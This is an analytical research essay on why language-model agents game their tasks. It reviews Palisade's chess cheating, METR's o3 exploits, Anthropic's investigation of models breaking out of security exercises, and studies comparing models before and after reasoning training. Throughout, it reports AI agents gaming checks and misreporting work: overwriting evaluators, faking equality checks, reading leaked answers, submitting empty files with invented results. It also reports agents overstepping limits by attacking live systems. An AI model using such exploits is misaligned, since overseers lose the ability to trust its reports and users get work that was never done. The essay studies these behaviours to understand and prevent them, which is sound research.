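The cheating in Palisade's chess experiment has no known source in training. TIME reported in February 2025 that the researchers ran hundreds of games with each of seven models. o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its games. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, attributed the cheating to general resourcefulness, saying that reinforcing models for solving difficult challenges trains them to be "relentless".

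This may be right, but the experiment couldn't test it, because Palisade couldn't see what the models' training had rewarded. The exact action was probably new to o1-preview, but the mechanism may well have been familiar. In one game, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to beat the engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". An agent might read its instructions this way because it is resourceful, or because the graders that trained it enforced only the literal wording of the task.

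Pretraining text probably doesn't explain the result by itself. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had presumably read similar stories about cheating, and they tried to cheat only after the researchers gave them hints. But o1 and o3-mini, also reasoning models, didn't cheat at all. Palisade had seen higher cheating rates from o1-preview in preliminary tests, and suspected that OpenAI had tightened its guardrails in the meantime. Outside testers can't be sure that a live service runs the same model from one week to the next. Later experiments adapted the chess setting to give researchers more control over what the agent loses by cheating.

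### o3's exploits and a related training record

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, provides more evidence because o3 used several types of exploit. It used exploits in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it used an exploit in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have exploited RE-Bench more because it could see the whole scoring function, or because the tasks were harder. The higher rate is consistent with both general resourcefulness and learned exploits. A visible scoring function makes a loophole easier to find, and it may also make the task resemble the training environments in which exploits were rewarded.

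Misunderstanding can't explain all of this. After o3 planned to return the grader's own answer on the graphics chip task, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

METR had no access to o3's training record, but OpenAI had published part of the record for a related model. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes exploits found by monitoring an unnamed model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini as it trained on coding tasks. Several of these exploits resemble o3's.

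| What o3 did in METR's tests | What the related model did in training |
|---|---|
| Found the correct answer that the grader had already computed, and returned it | Decompiled leftover files to get the reference solution, or read the expected values out of the test files |
| Replaced the equality check so that any comparison came out as equal | Wrote its own version of a software library to overwrite the library's verification functions |
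| Replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score | Changed code that the tests relied on, so that they passed trivially |

All three rows match fairly well in mechanism, but none matches in the exact action. Baker and colleagues also found that general exploits, once they appeared, were quickly reinforced and spread to nearly every training environment. OpenAI patched the two most widespread ones. The table makes it hard to argue that these exploits were so unusual that o3 must have invented them, but it doesn't prove that o3 learned them in training, since the monitored model may not have been o3.

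METR's most revealing example is an exploit that couldn't work. On a task about programming contest problems, o3 often assumed that it had been given the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as specification gaming because training seemed likely to have instilled it. I think the missing answers support this inference. I'd expect a resourceful agent to check what was available and use that, while an agent repeating a learned exploit might try to use something that was available during training.

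However, o3 could also have expected to find solutions because of what it read in pretraining, since public collections of contest problems often include them. Unlike METR, OpenAI could test this by checking whether training had rewarded the agent for reading such answers.

### The incidents in Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment shows how far a developer can trace an exploit back to training using its own records. In each of the four break-ins it covers, a model was trying to find a secret on a fictional target as a security exercise. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models' actions went well outside the intended exercise, so it is reasonable to ask where they learned to act this way.

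Anthropic concluded that the models were trying to complete their assigned task. It found no evidence of further goals, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. It faulted the models for pursuing the task recklessly and for reasoning that was biased towards carrying on.

Anthropic examined the motive in the Claude Mythos 5 incident by replaying the run from chosen points with edited evidence. In replays from just before the model committed to its harmful plan, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. When a line stated outright that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the same route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Its stated belief that everything was simulated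 therefore doesn't fully explain its actions.

Persistence is part of the explanation. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. But in another incident, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, which a fault in the testing software prevented. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. An investigator who read only its later actions could think the model was unusually determined when it actually had no way to stop.

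Anthropic then searched for the source of the biased reasoning, and the results depended on the level of description:

- It saw nothing in training that came near the severity of the Mythos 5 incident.
- In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, or one in 4,000, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation.
- Late in training, in about 2% of episodes, or one in 50, the model recognised some constraint and argued its way past it. The most common argument was that the tests wouldn't check.

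So the behaviour was unprecedented, rare or fairly routine, depending on which description one picks.

The episodes in which the model excused its actions by saying it was in a simulation mostly came from a group of computer-use tasks. In some of these tasks, a flaw made the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried things such as guessing large numbers of passwords. The model was right that the websites were simulated. Anthropic suggests that because so many training environments are simulations, its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. The model could have learned this tendency in sound environments, where it was harmless, even though it is dangerous elsewhere.

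During Mythos 5's training, the rate of the simulation excuse on these computer tasks fell from 0.65% to 0.14%. Anthropic takes trends like this as a sign that its environments don't directly reward biased reasoning. I find this persuasive but not conclusive, because the overall rate can fall even while training favours the behaviour on a few tasks. Comparing rewards within each task, as OpenAI did with the goblins, would be a more direct test.

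Anthropic found that Mythos 5's training lacked environments that reward a model for accepting failure. The company had built a few, in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and only accepting failure earned a reward. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without, and released the version without them, which employees found much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it with a broader set of such environments. On a ten-point scale where higher means more biased, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This fits the argument that agents need to be rewarded for giving up. It also shows a weakness of tracing, because searching for behavior that training rewarded can't reveal a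 lesson that training left out.

Anthropic suspects that specification gaming learned in flawed environments is the main reason some of its models are more willing than others to break out of a test environment. Its best evidence comes from a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on exploitable environments, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Rewarding exploits can evidently lead to such attacks, but Anthropic has not confirmed whether it led to the four incidents.

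### How much novelty and familiarity prove

An exploit on a hard task doesn't help the investigator choose between the explanations if a search shows that training rewarded the same mechanism. It isn't evidence against general resourcefulness either, since a resourceful agent would also have used it. To show that the agent has learned only specific exploits, the investigator also needs to see it behave honestly on hard, unfamiliar tasks.

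If the search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Suppose the investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that training rewarded this mechanism, and uses the invented exploit rates from the earlier formula.

| Chance that the search would find a real precedent | Chance of a hidden precedent after finding nothing | Likelihood ratio for general resourcefulness |
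|---|---|---|
| 0% (no search) | 50% | 1.9 |
| 60% | 29% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 5% | 12 |

Baker and colleagues used a model to monitor training for the two most widespread exploits. The monitor detected 60% of cases from the agent's actions and outputs alone, and 95% when it could also read the agent's reasoning. These rates are for single attempts. A search for a common exploit would do better because it has many chances to catch it, but a search for an exploit that nobody has thought to describe could do much worse.

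Novelty can therefore be fairly strong evidence, but only for someone who has searched well, which in practice means the developer. An outsider who calls an exploit novel is often in the situation described in the table's first row. Outsiders can try other tasks, look for the exploit in public text, test successive releases and perhaps estimate how common a habit is by replaying public conversations, but none of these methods reveals what training rewarded. Williams and colleagues found that replaying public conversations was less accurate than using OpenAI's own data but still informative.

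A developer can read the training transcripts, compare the rewards for attempts with and without the exploit, and find the checkpoint at which it became common. To help decide which tasks to examine first, *SimHack* (2026) ranks training tasks by how much exploits on other tasks would increase if an exploit on that task were reinforced. Its three highest-ranked tasks were different programming problems on which the model took shortcuts or hard-coded answers. These weren't simply the most frequent failures, so a developer who inspected only the most common exploits might miss the ones that spread to other tasks.

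Outside investigators can do some of this work if a developer gives them access. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred and to employees, who may share confidential information.

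## Comparing models before and after reasoning training

People outside a company can't search its training records, but they can sometimes compare its models. Several companies have released both a model from before reasoning training and the reasoning model they trained from it. If both models attempt the same tasks with the same tools, their shared pretraining can't explain a difference in exploit rates. The investigator then checks whether the difference is concentrated on tasks that resemble those used in training.

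The French company Mistral made one of these pairs. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the company trained a reasoning model, Magistral Medium, from Mistral Medium 3 by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on reasoning written by other models. The tasks were maths problems with checkable answers and programming-contest problems with tests. A response earned a reward of 0.1 for being in the right format and another 0.9 if it was also correct. Mistral also tried to remove faulty tasks, for example by dropping maths problems where most of a model's attempts agreed on an answer that contradicted the official one.

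This training gave the model few chances to learn the exploits described so far. The model wrote a response and the grader checked it, so there were no test files to edit and no folder to search for the answer, although code can still attack a grader that runs it. But the training also gave the model no reason to admit failure. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studies models that search for answers to science questions instead of deriving them, and conjectures that this kind of reward causes the behavior. The paper doesn't claim to have shown this, and calls a controlled training experiment the natural next step.

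### Eight settings and four pairs of models

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models in eight settings. They classify the two programming settings and data entry as coding and the other five as non-coding.

| Setting | What counts as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Data entry | Making up a summary of an article whose file is empty |
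| Customer service | Withholding the link for rating the conversation more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a rival Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that, according to the prompt, will score highly |
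| Multiple choice, reward action | Choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2 (a later version than the one described above), Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers also publish its intermediate stages. The exploit rate was higher after reasoning training in all four pairs. The relative increase ranged from 32% for OLMo to 170%, with DeepSeek second lowest at 56%. Averaged across the pairs, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings. The rise averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

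These are relative increases, and the paper shows the absolute rates behind them only in a chart. A relative increase can look dramatic when the starting rate is low. Here is an example with invented starting rates and roughly the published increases:

| | Before | After | Relative increase | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2% | 8% | 300% | 6 | 1.45 |
| Non-coding | 30% | 43% | 43% | 13 | 0.57 |

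In this example, reasoning training adds more than twice as many exploits per hundred attempts outside coding as it does in coding. But the effect is still larger in coding on the log-odds scale used in the earlier formula. An investigator should use percentage points to measure how much harm the training did, and probably log-odds to measure how strongly it pushed the model towards exploits.

Averaging the relative increases across settings makes the problem worse. If the exploit rate rose by 50% in each of two coding settings and from 1% to 9% in a third setting, the average relative increase would be 300%, nearly all of it from the setting where exploits were rare to begin with. Data entry could well be such a setting, because some of the earlier models were too weak to exploit it.

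The customer service and email measures have the opposite problem. Each is a difference between two rates, and the researchers count a negative difference as zero. A model that treats both kinds of customer alike will therefore show a small positive exploit rate about half the time by chance. This adds a similar amount of noise before and after training, which makes the relative increase outside coding look smaller than it is.

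### Why the pattern fits both explanations

The rise outside coding is evidence that what the models learned in training transferred to other settings. These models all trained on maths and coding problems, and it is hard to imagine a maths problem that rewards a model for hiding the feedback link from an angry customer. If the models had learned only specific coding exploits, results in the other five settings should have stayed roughly the same.

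But transfer doesn't show what kind of environment the habit came from. Flawed coding environments could have taught the models to look for loopholes, and this habit could have spread to sales and email, which is the mixed case. Some of the models also had reinforcement learning on a broader set of tasks, graded by reward models (models trained to score responses). Seeking a good score from a reward model is fairly similar to seeking a good rating from a customer, so the habit could also have come from this training.

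The concentration of gaming in coding tasks seems to favour learned exploits as the explanation, since the training included so much coding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the models may have used similar exploits in training, or may have generalised from harmless reasoning on coding tasks.

There are two other possible reasons for the concentration, and one is ability. To pass every test in the programming settings, including the wrong one, a model must either solve most of the problem or hard-code many answers. A model that is better at programming can do this more often even if it has no greater tendency to cheat.

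The other reason is that the researchers describe the coding settings as impossible to complete in a normal way. The model has to pass a test that is wrong, for example, or summarize a file that is empty. In the other settings, it can usually do its job without exploiting anything, although it can't meet the sales quota honestly either. General resourcefulness predicts that exploits will rise most where honest work fails, so both explanations predict the largest rise in the coding settings. Telling them apart would require impossible tasks outside coding, and coding tasks that are easy to do honestly but can still be exploited.

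### Longer reasoning and direct instructions

Reasoning models write much more before they act, and the extra reasoning may itself lead them to exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this by varying how much six frontier models could reason, for example from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) for the Claude models. All six had higher exploit rates at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced its exploits. In the sales setting, the Claude models exploited less with more effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited more.

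The two Claude models exploited their tasks at least as often with reasoning turned off as at any other setting. This doesn't fit well with the idea that agents find exploits by listing their options. Extra thinking can help a model find a loophole, but it can also help the model notice that users wouldn't want the loophole used. The small overall effect suggests that the differences within the four pairs come mostly from what training changed and not just from longer reasoning. This inference is rough because the six models were not the ones in the pairs.

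After reasoning training, the models also more often mentioned facts that make an exploit possible, for example, that the data-entry grader would accept any summary of the right length. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the earlier models overlooked these facts or just didn't mention them.

The researchers also told frontier models not to use the specific exploit in each setting. Exploit rates fell to nearly zero in the sales setting but changed much less in the programming settings. The models may have misjudged which sales they could record, and their habit of passing tests may be more deeply ingrained, which would fit learned exploits. But the instruction is also harder to follow in the programming settings, because an honest model has to leave a visible test failing rather than just leave out a sale.

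### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

The gap is much larger in Thaman's benchmark, where agents can always do the task honestly. DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 was trained mainly to imitate examples, while R1-Zero was trained directly with reinforcement learning.

However, neither model is the "before" version of the other. V3's training on examples may have taught it to work the way people expect, and R1-Zero never had that training. Some of the gap could come from V3 becoming more honest than the pretrained model, rather than from R1-Zero becoming less honest. Thaman presents the comparison as strong evidence about training pipelines dominated by reinforcement learning, not as a test of reinforcement learning alone.

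Each model attempted 40 six-step task instances, with each step scored separately, plus 35 chains in which later steps depend on earlier ones. That makes about 275 observations per model. Thaman gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, which implies roughly 2 exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. R1-Zero's rate is about 23 times V3's, but with so few exploits by V3, the true ratio could easily be 5 or 100.

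Even V3's two exploits are doubtful, so V3 may not have exploited anything. Thaman lists V3's main exploit type as reading leaked information. Thaman checked 50 runs that the automatic classifier had flagged and found three false alarms, all borderline cases of this type.

The observations also aren't fully independent, because six of them can come from one task instance. If each instance and each chain counted only once, R1-Zero's interval would widen to roughly 7% to 23%. That is still far above V3's rate, so the gap is real, but its size is uncertain.

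Thaman also reports that the gap appears in all four families of tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because V3's figures are hard to reconcile with the sample size. With about 70 observations per family, a single exploit would give a rate of about 1.5%, but the paper reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 in every family.

### Which exploits the models used

The models differed in the types of exploit they used as well as in how often they used them. These are some of the 13 models Thaman tested:

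| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks | Main exploit types |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | Reading leaked information |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | Reading leaked information; exploiting weak checks on the output |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | Faking or skipping steps; exploiting weak checks on the output |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | Reading leaked information; special-casing |
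| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | Faking or skipping steps; tampering |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | Tampering; faking or skipping steps |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | Faking or skipping steps; tampering |

In one run, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small model on it and report the model's performance. R1-Zero read the submission checker, worked out that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. This takes more initiative than V3's typical exploit, which was to read a file left in the wrong place.

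R1-Zero, o1 and o3 have the same two main exploit types, even though they come from two companies whose training environments probably had different flaws. This is some evidence that the models have a general habit of exploiting whatever loopholes a task has. But the companies could also have made similar mistakes in their environments, since it is easy to write a test that checks whether a file exists without reading it.

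On the harder tasks, R1-Zero's exploit rate rose by 8.4 percentage points and V3's by only 3.3. We'd expect this if reasoning training makes models resourceful when honest work is difficult. In log-odds, however, V3's rate rose more, by 1.9 compared with 0.6 for R1-Zero. V3's figure depends on those two doubtful exploits, so we can't tell from the data whether reasoning training made difficulty matter more.

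Thaman found another sign that difficulty matters. Exploit rates rose sharply when a chain reached five steps, and the rise was steeper for models with extensive reasoning training. The fifth step is the first that the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the pattern across models is much stronger evidence than the curve for any one model.

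Thaman also compared models within other companies. At OpenAI, o3 had a far higher exploit rate than GPT-4o. At Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Thaman classes as less focused on reasoning. But Sonnet 4.5 is newer, so the difference could reflect Anthropic's progress in reducing exploits. Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Sonnet 4.5 too, yet the model had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks. Developers can apparently offset most of any effect reasoning training has on exploit rates, at least on tasks like these.

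Finally, Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit by restricting file access, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step and protecting the grader. Each measure helped on its own, and together they cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Agents still completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before.

This shows that closing loopholes works, but it limits what agents can do without changing what they have learned. The low remaining rate might count against general resourcefulness, because a very resourceful agent should have found other loopholes. But Thaman's classifier uses fixed rules based on known exploits, so it could miss a new exploit and classify the agent as honest.

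### Is gaming "structural"?

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, argue that specification gaming is a "structural consequence" of optimising an imperfect reward with a capable model, not an artefact of particular training choices. They tested this with text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017. Some of these puzzles have both an observed reward, which the agent earns, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. An agent that games such a puzzle should get a high observed reward and a much lower hidden one.

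Before training any models, they tested several existing ones, including an ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen3-235B and a reasoning version.

| Puzzle | Ordinary model: observed / hidden | Reasoning model: observed / hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race: complete laps, with points for crossing arrow tiles | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Absent Supervisor: avoid a shortcut that costs points only when a supervisor is watching | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
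| Tomato Watering: water plants, with a bucket that makes them all look watered | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

The reasoning model has a larger gap than the ordinary model in Tomato Watering but a slightly smaller one in Absent Supervisor, which doesn't fit the claim that reasoning training always increases gaming. In Boat Race, the reasoning model completed laps as the designers intended, while the ordinary model did badly on both scores. Giving the ordinary model the same limit of 16,000 tokens didn't help there. Telling it to complete laps raised its hidden reward to 22.0, still less than half of what the reasoning model achieved without that hint.

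I wouldn't call the ordinary model's performance in Boat Race gaming, because it didn't earn a high score. It may not have understood the puzzle. The prompts gave the models only the grid, their symbol on it, the available moves and a short history, and didn't mention a goal or reward. A model that doesn't know how the puzzle is scored can't really look for an exploit, though it may find one by accident. Misunderstanding a puzzle can also look like good behavior, as when the reasoning model earned a high hidden reward in a puzzle about accepting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

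The main evidence for the claim about structure comes from the training experiments. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the puzzles. All four started near the lowest possible scores, without the gap between observed and hidden reward that appeared later. In Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile, which raised their observed reward to about 22 while their hidden reward ended near zero. Larger models, rewards for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory and a bonus for varied output all failed to fix this.

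However, these experiments changed the model without fixing the flaw in the environment, so the exploit still earned its reward in every one. In Boat Race, the reasoning version of Qwen3 earned about 24 points for honest laps, hardly more than the smaller models earned by stepping back and forth. Even if the smaller models had discovered laps, they would have gained almost nothing by switching. The results show that a capable model will reliably learn an exploit that a flawed environment rewards, which is the first half of the learned-exploits explanation, but they don't show that a sound environment would produce exploits.

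The Distributional Shift puzzle suggests otherwise. Its observed reward is also the intended one, and training worked well at every model size. In another puzzle, several models learned to walk into the water even though its reward was also sound, but they failed at the task because they mistook the water for the goal, rather than exploiting the reward.

Training on the flawed puzzles sometimes improved the intended behaviour too. In Absent Supervisor, the 14B model's hidden reward, which measures what the designers intended, rose from about −62 to about 25, while its observed reward rose to about 40. Çağatan and Zhao emphasise the gap that opened between the two scores, but the trained agent's hidden reward was still far better than the untrained one's. They didn't test whether the trained models became more likely to exploit coding or tool-use tasks, though they call this an important next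 step. Without such a test, the study can't distinguish a specific exploit from a general habit.

### What else changes between the two models

The earlier model in a pair may be too weak to exploit a task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold in one exploitable environment. Qwen2.5-1.5B finished training with an exploit rate of only 8% and, when questioned directly, showed little understanding of how its grader could be fooled. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters showed much more.

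One remedy is to compare the two models only on tasks where both can carry out the exploit when asked. This restriction may remove a real effect, because being able to find exploits is part of general resourcefulness. Investigators should report results with and without it.

The two models may also differ in other parts of their training. The developers used both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, between the two OLMo stages that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared. Either could have caused the 32% increase.

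Another problem is that OLMo's developers had already trained the earlier model to imitate reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. These are the later models in two of the other pairs, and both exploited more than their predecessors. The earlier OLMo model could have learned some of this behavior before the comparison began, which may be why OLMo's increase was the smallest.

A base model isn't a completely clean starting point either. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers added reasoning traces and instruction data late in the base model's training because this improved its scores. In one comparison, adding them raised the average maths score from 43.1 to 48.7. A base model like this has already been trained on many examples of persistent reasoning, so comparing it with a reasoning model will understate the effect of reasoning training.

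### Testing a series of checkpoints

A better design follows one training run through many checkpoints. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) does this with 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think. It measures how often the model's answers to 76 prompts show power-seeking, such as evading shutdown or deceiving people. Power-seeking isn't specification gaming, but the same method would work for both.

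| Stage | Answers showing power-seeking |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The measured rate of the behaviour nearly doubled by step 200 but ended at roughly half its starting level, so the apparent effect of training depends on which rows an investigator compares. Comparing the first row with only one of these later points would also hide that much of the early rise came from DPO, before reinforcement learning began. The later decline is much clearer than the peak at step 200, which may be partly noise, since its confidence interval runs from 34% to 58% and the two judging models agreed on only 55% of answers there.

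Alparslan and colleagues also tested the larger 32B model at its first and last stages, and found that power-seeking answers fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a 32% rise in exploits between the same two stages. The benchmarks are very different, but the fall in power-seeking answers suggests that the rise in exploits wasn't part of a general rise in bad behaviour.

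Checkpoints are most useful when the investigator also knows what the environments rewarded. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to this. The researchers trained models on medical and science questions using either a weak grader, which agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements, or a strong one, which agreed on 92%. Every 25 training iterations, they measured how much of the newly earned credit the panel would have rejected. The stronger grader reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. Because the researchers knew how the graders differed, they could separate real improvement from exploitation during training.

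To apply this to agents, an investigator would record when each exploit first earned a reward, then test every checkpoint on the same set of easy and hard tasks, some familiar and some not. They would also check whether the model could carry out the exploits at each checkpoint. If exploits of unfamiliar types became more common before any exploit had earned a reward, that would be strong evidence for general resourcefulness. An increase only afterwards would favour learned exploits or the mixed case. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a related change over training, in which a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions.

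The main expense is running enough attempts. Reliably distinguishing an exploit rate of 2% from one of 5% takes about 600 attempts at each checkpoint, so a series of 16 checkpoints needs nearly 10,000. At the $5 to $50 per attempt that Thaman reports for frontier models, the series would cost about $50,000 to $500,000. Small open models are much cheaper to run.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) released the code, data and model checkpoints from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, their work at the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, they trained OLMo 3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on programming-contest environments, and the training consistently produced specification gaming. Anyone could run these checkpoints on the customer-service, email and sales tasks to see whether models that have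 learned to exploit code also exploit those tasks.

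## Training on some exploit types and testing on others

People who compare a company's models usually don't know which exploits the training rewarded. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model some types of exploit themselves, then testing it on tasks where only other types work. A model that has learned specific exploits should rarely exploit the new tasks, while one that has learned to look for loopholes should exploit many of them.

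Because the researchers deliberately make the training environments flawed, the model's use of held-out exploit types would be evidence for the mixed case, in which flawed environments teach a general habit. A separate comparison is needed to test whether sound environments would teach the same habit.

### Setting up the experiment

The investigator starts with a list of exploit types and builds tasks for each. *Investigating reward hacking*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 exploit types. Some exploits are trivial, such as putting a particular string in a comment, while others are hard for today's open models. In one of the harder exploits, the grader computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the model's code, so the code can change those inputs to ones with known answers.

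Each exploit type has its own flawed grader, in addition to a secure grader. A solution that passes the flawed grader but fails the secure one is probably an exploit, though it may instead be an honest solution with a bug that the flawed grader didn't test for.

The investigator then splits the exploit types into a training group and a held-out group, measures the model's exploit rate on each, trains the model on the training group and measures both rates again. The investigator takes each measurement twice, once with a prompt that asks the model to look for exploits and once with a prompt that only gives the task.

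Testing a model with and without a request to use an exploit separates ability from inclination. A model that uses the exploit only when asked has the ability but not the inclination. If a model fails even when asked, its good behaviour on the ordinary prompt isn't evidence about its inclination. Experiments that always include the request can't measure inclination. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, for example, the models were tasked with finding loopholes in both training and testing, so the transfer the paper found was in ability.

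Asking a model to exploit a task is an imperfect test of ability, since the model may refuse or not try very hard. Unrequested exploits don't always show inclination, either. In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits came with no such words, and these looked like accidents. At a later checkpoint, 16.7% of 192 exploits came with no such words.

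The experiment also needs a control, because almost any extra training can change a model's exploit rate. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of exploits and, for comparison, on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The comparison training also raised the exploit rate in most settings. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's safeguards, and that the model may have understood the question format better after training.

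The best control is a model trained by the same method on the same problems with sound graders. Suppose a model uses held-out exploits in 5% of attempts before training, 15% after training with sound graders and 40% after training with flawed ones. Rewarded exploits would then account for 25 points of the 35-point rise. If the training was reinforcement learning, the other 10 points would be evidence for general resourcefulness. If the model only imitated honest solutions, they would be much weaker evidence, because imitation doesn't reward the model for persisting until something works.

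### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix shows the results for every combination of trained and tested types. The numbers in this one are invented:

| Trained on | Tested on altering the tests | Tested on overriding the comparison | Tested on reading a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Altering the tests | 60% | 40% | 8% |
| Overriding the comparison | 40% | 60% | 8% |
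| Reading a leaked answer | 8% | 8% | 60% |

The 60% figures measure how well the model learned the exploits it trained on, and the 40% and 8% figures are for held-out types. The investigator can compare them by calculating a *transferred share*, the rise on the held-out type divided by the rise on the trained type. For a held-out rate of 8%, this is (8 − 5) / (60 − 5), or about 5%. For 40%, it is (40 − 5) / (60 − 5), or about 64%.

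In this matrix, the model has learned something that covers two ways of tampering with the grader but hardly extends to leaked answers.

The transferred share depends on the scale used to calculate it. On the log-odds scale used earlier, the same numbers give shares of about 15% and 76%. The share also becomes unstable if the model barely learned the trained exploits, because the divisor is then close to zero. The held-out types may also start from different baselines, so the calculation needs a separate baseline for each type.

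An average over many types can also easily seem more precise than it is. Suppose exploit rates vary between types with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The average over 13 held-out types then has a standard error of about 8 points, however many attempts the model makes at each. Repeating the experiment with different splits would show how much the result depends on which types were held out.

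### EleutherAI's results

EleutherAI trained its models to imitate 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, going through the examples ten times. It then tested the models on the other 13 types.

| Model | Held-out exploits when asked to look | Held-out exploits when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) | about 35% | under 5% |

The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS was much more likely to use them without being asked. It exploited about 70% as often unasked as it did when asked, compared with less than 15% for Qwen. Testing the models only by asking for exploits would have missed this difference.

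This suggests that whether rewarded exploits turn into a general habit may depend on the model. The same examples seem to have given one model a general inclination to exploit tasks and the other mostly the skill to do so. EleutherAI saw the same pattern in the rest of the GPT-OSS and Qwen families, although Qwen 3 4B was too weak to be worth studying further. Developers therefore can't assume that a result from another company's model applies to their own.

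We don't know why the families differ. One possibility is that the types held out of EleutherAI's training weren't new to GPT-OSS. OpenAI had already given the model reasoning training, and if some of that training rewarded similar exploits, the 371 examples may have brought back behavior the model had already learned. The experiment would then overstate how far new exploits spread. Repeating it on OLMo 3, whose training data is public, would help settle this.

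The results are also weaker evidence of inventiveness than they first appear, because training generally made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were exceptions. For example, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B managed to replace the grader's functions with fake ones only after training.

EleutherAI also put a hint in every problem description, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which the model could in principle work out the exploit. The 25% figure is therefore the rate at which GPT-OSS used loopholes that the task had partly revealed, whereas an agent at work usually has to find the loophole itself. The training may simply have taught the model to act on such hints, which would help with all 26 types.

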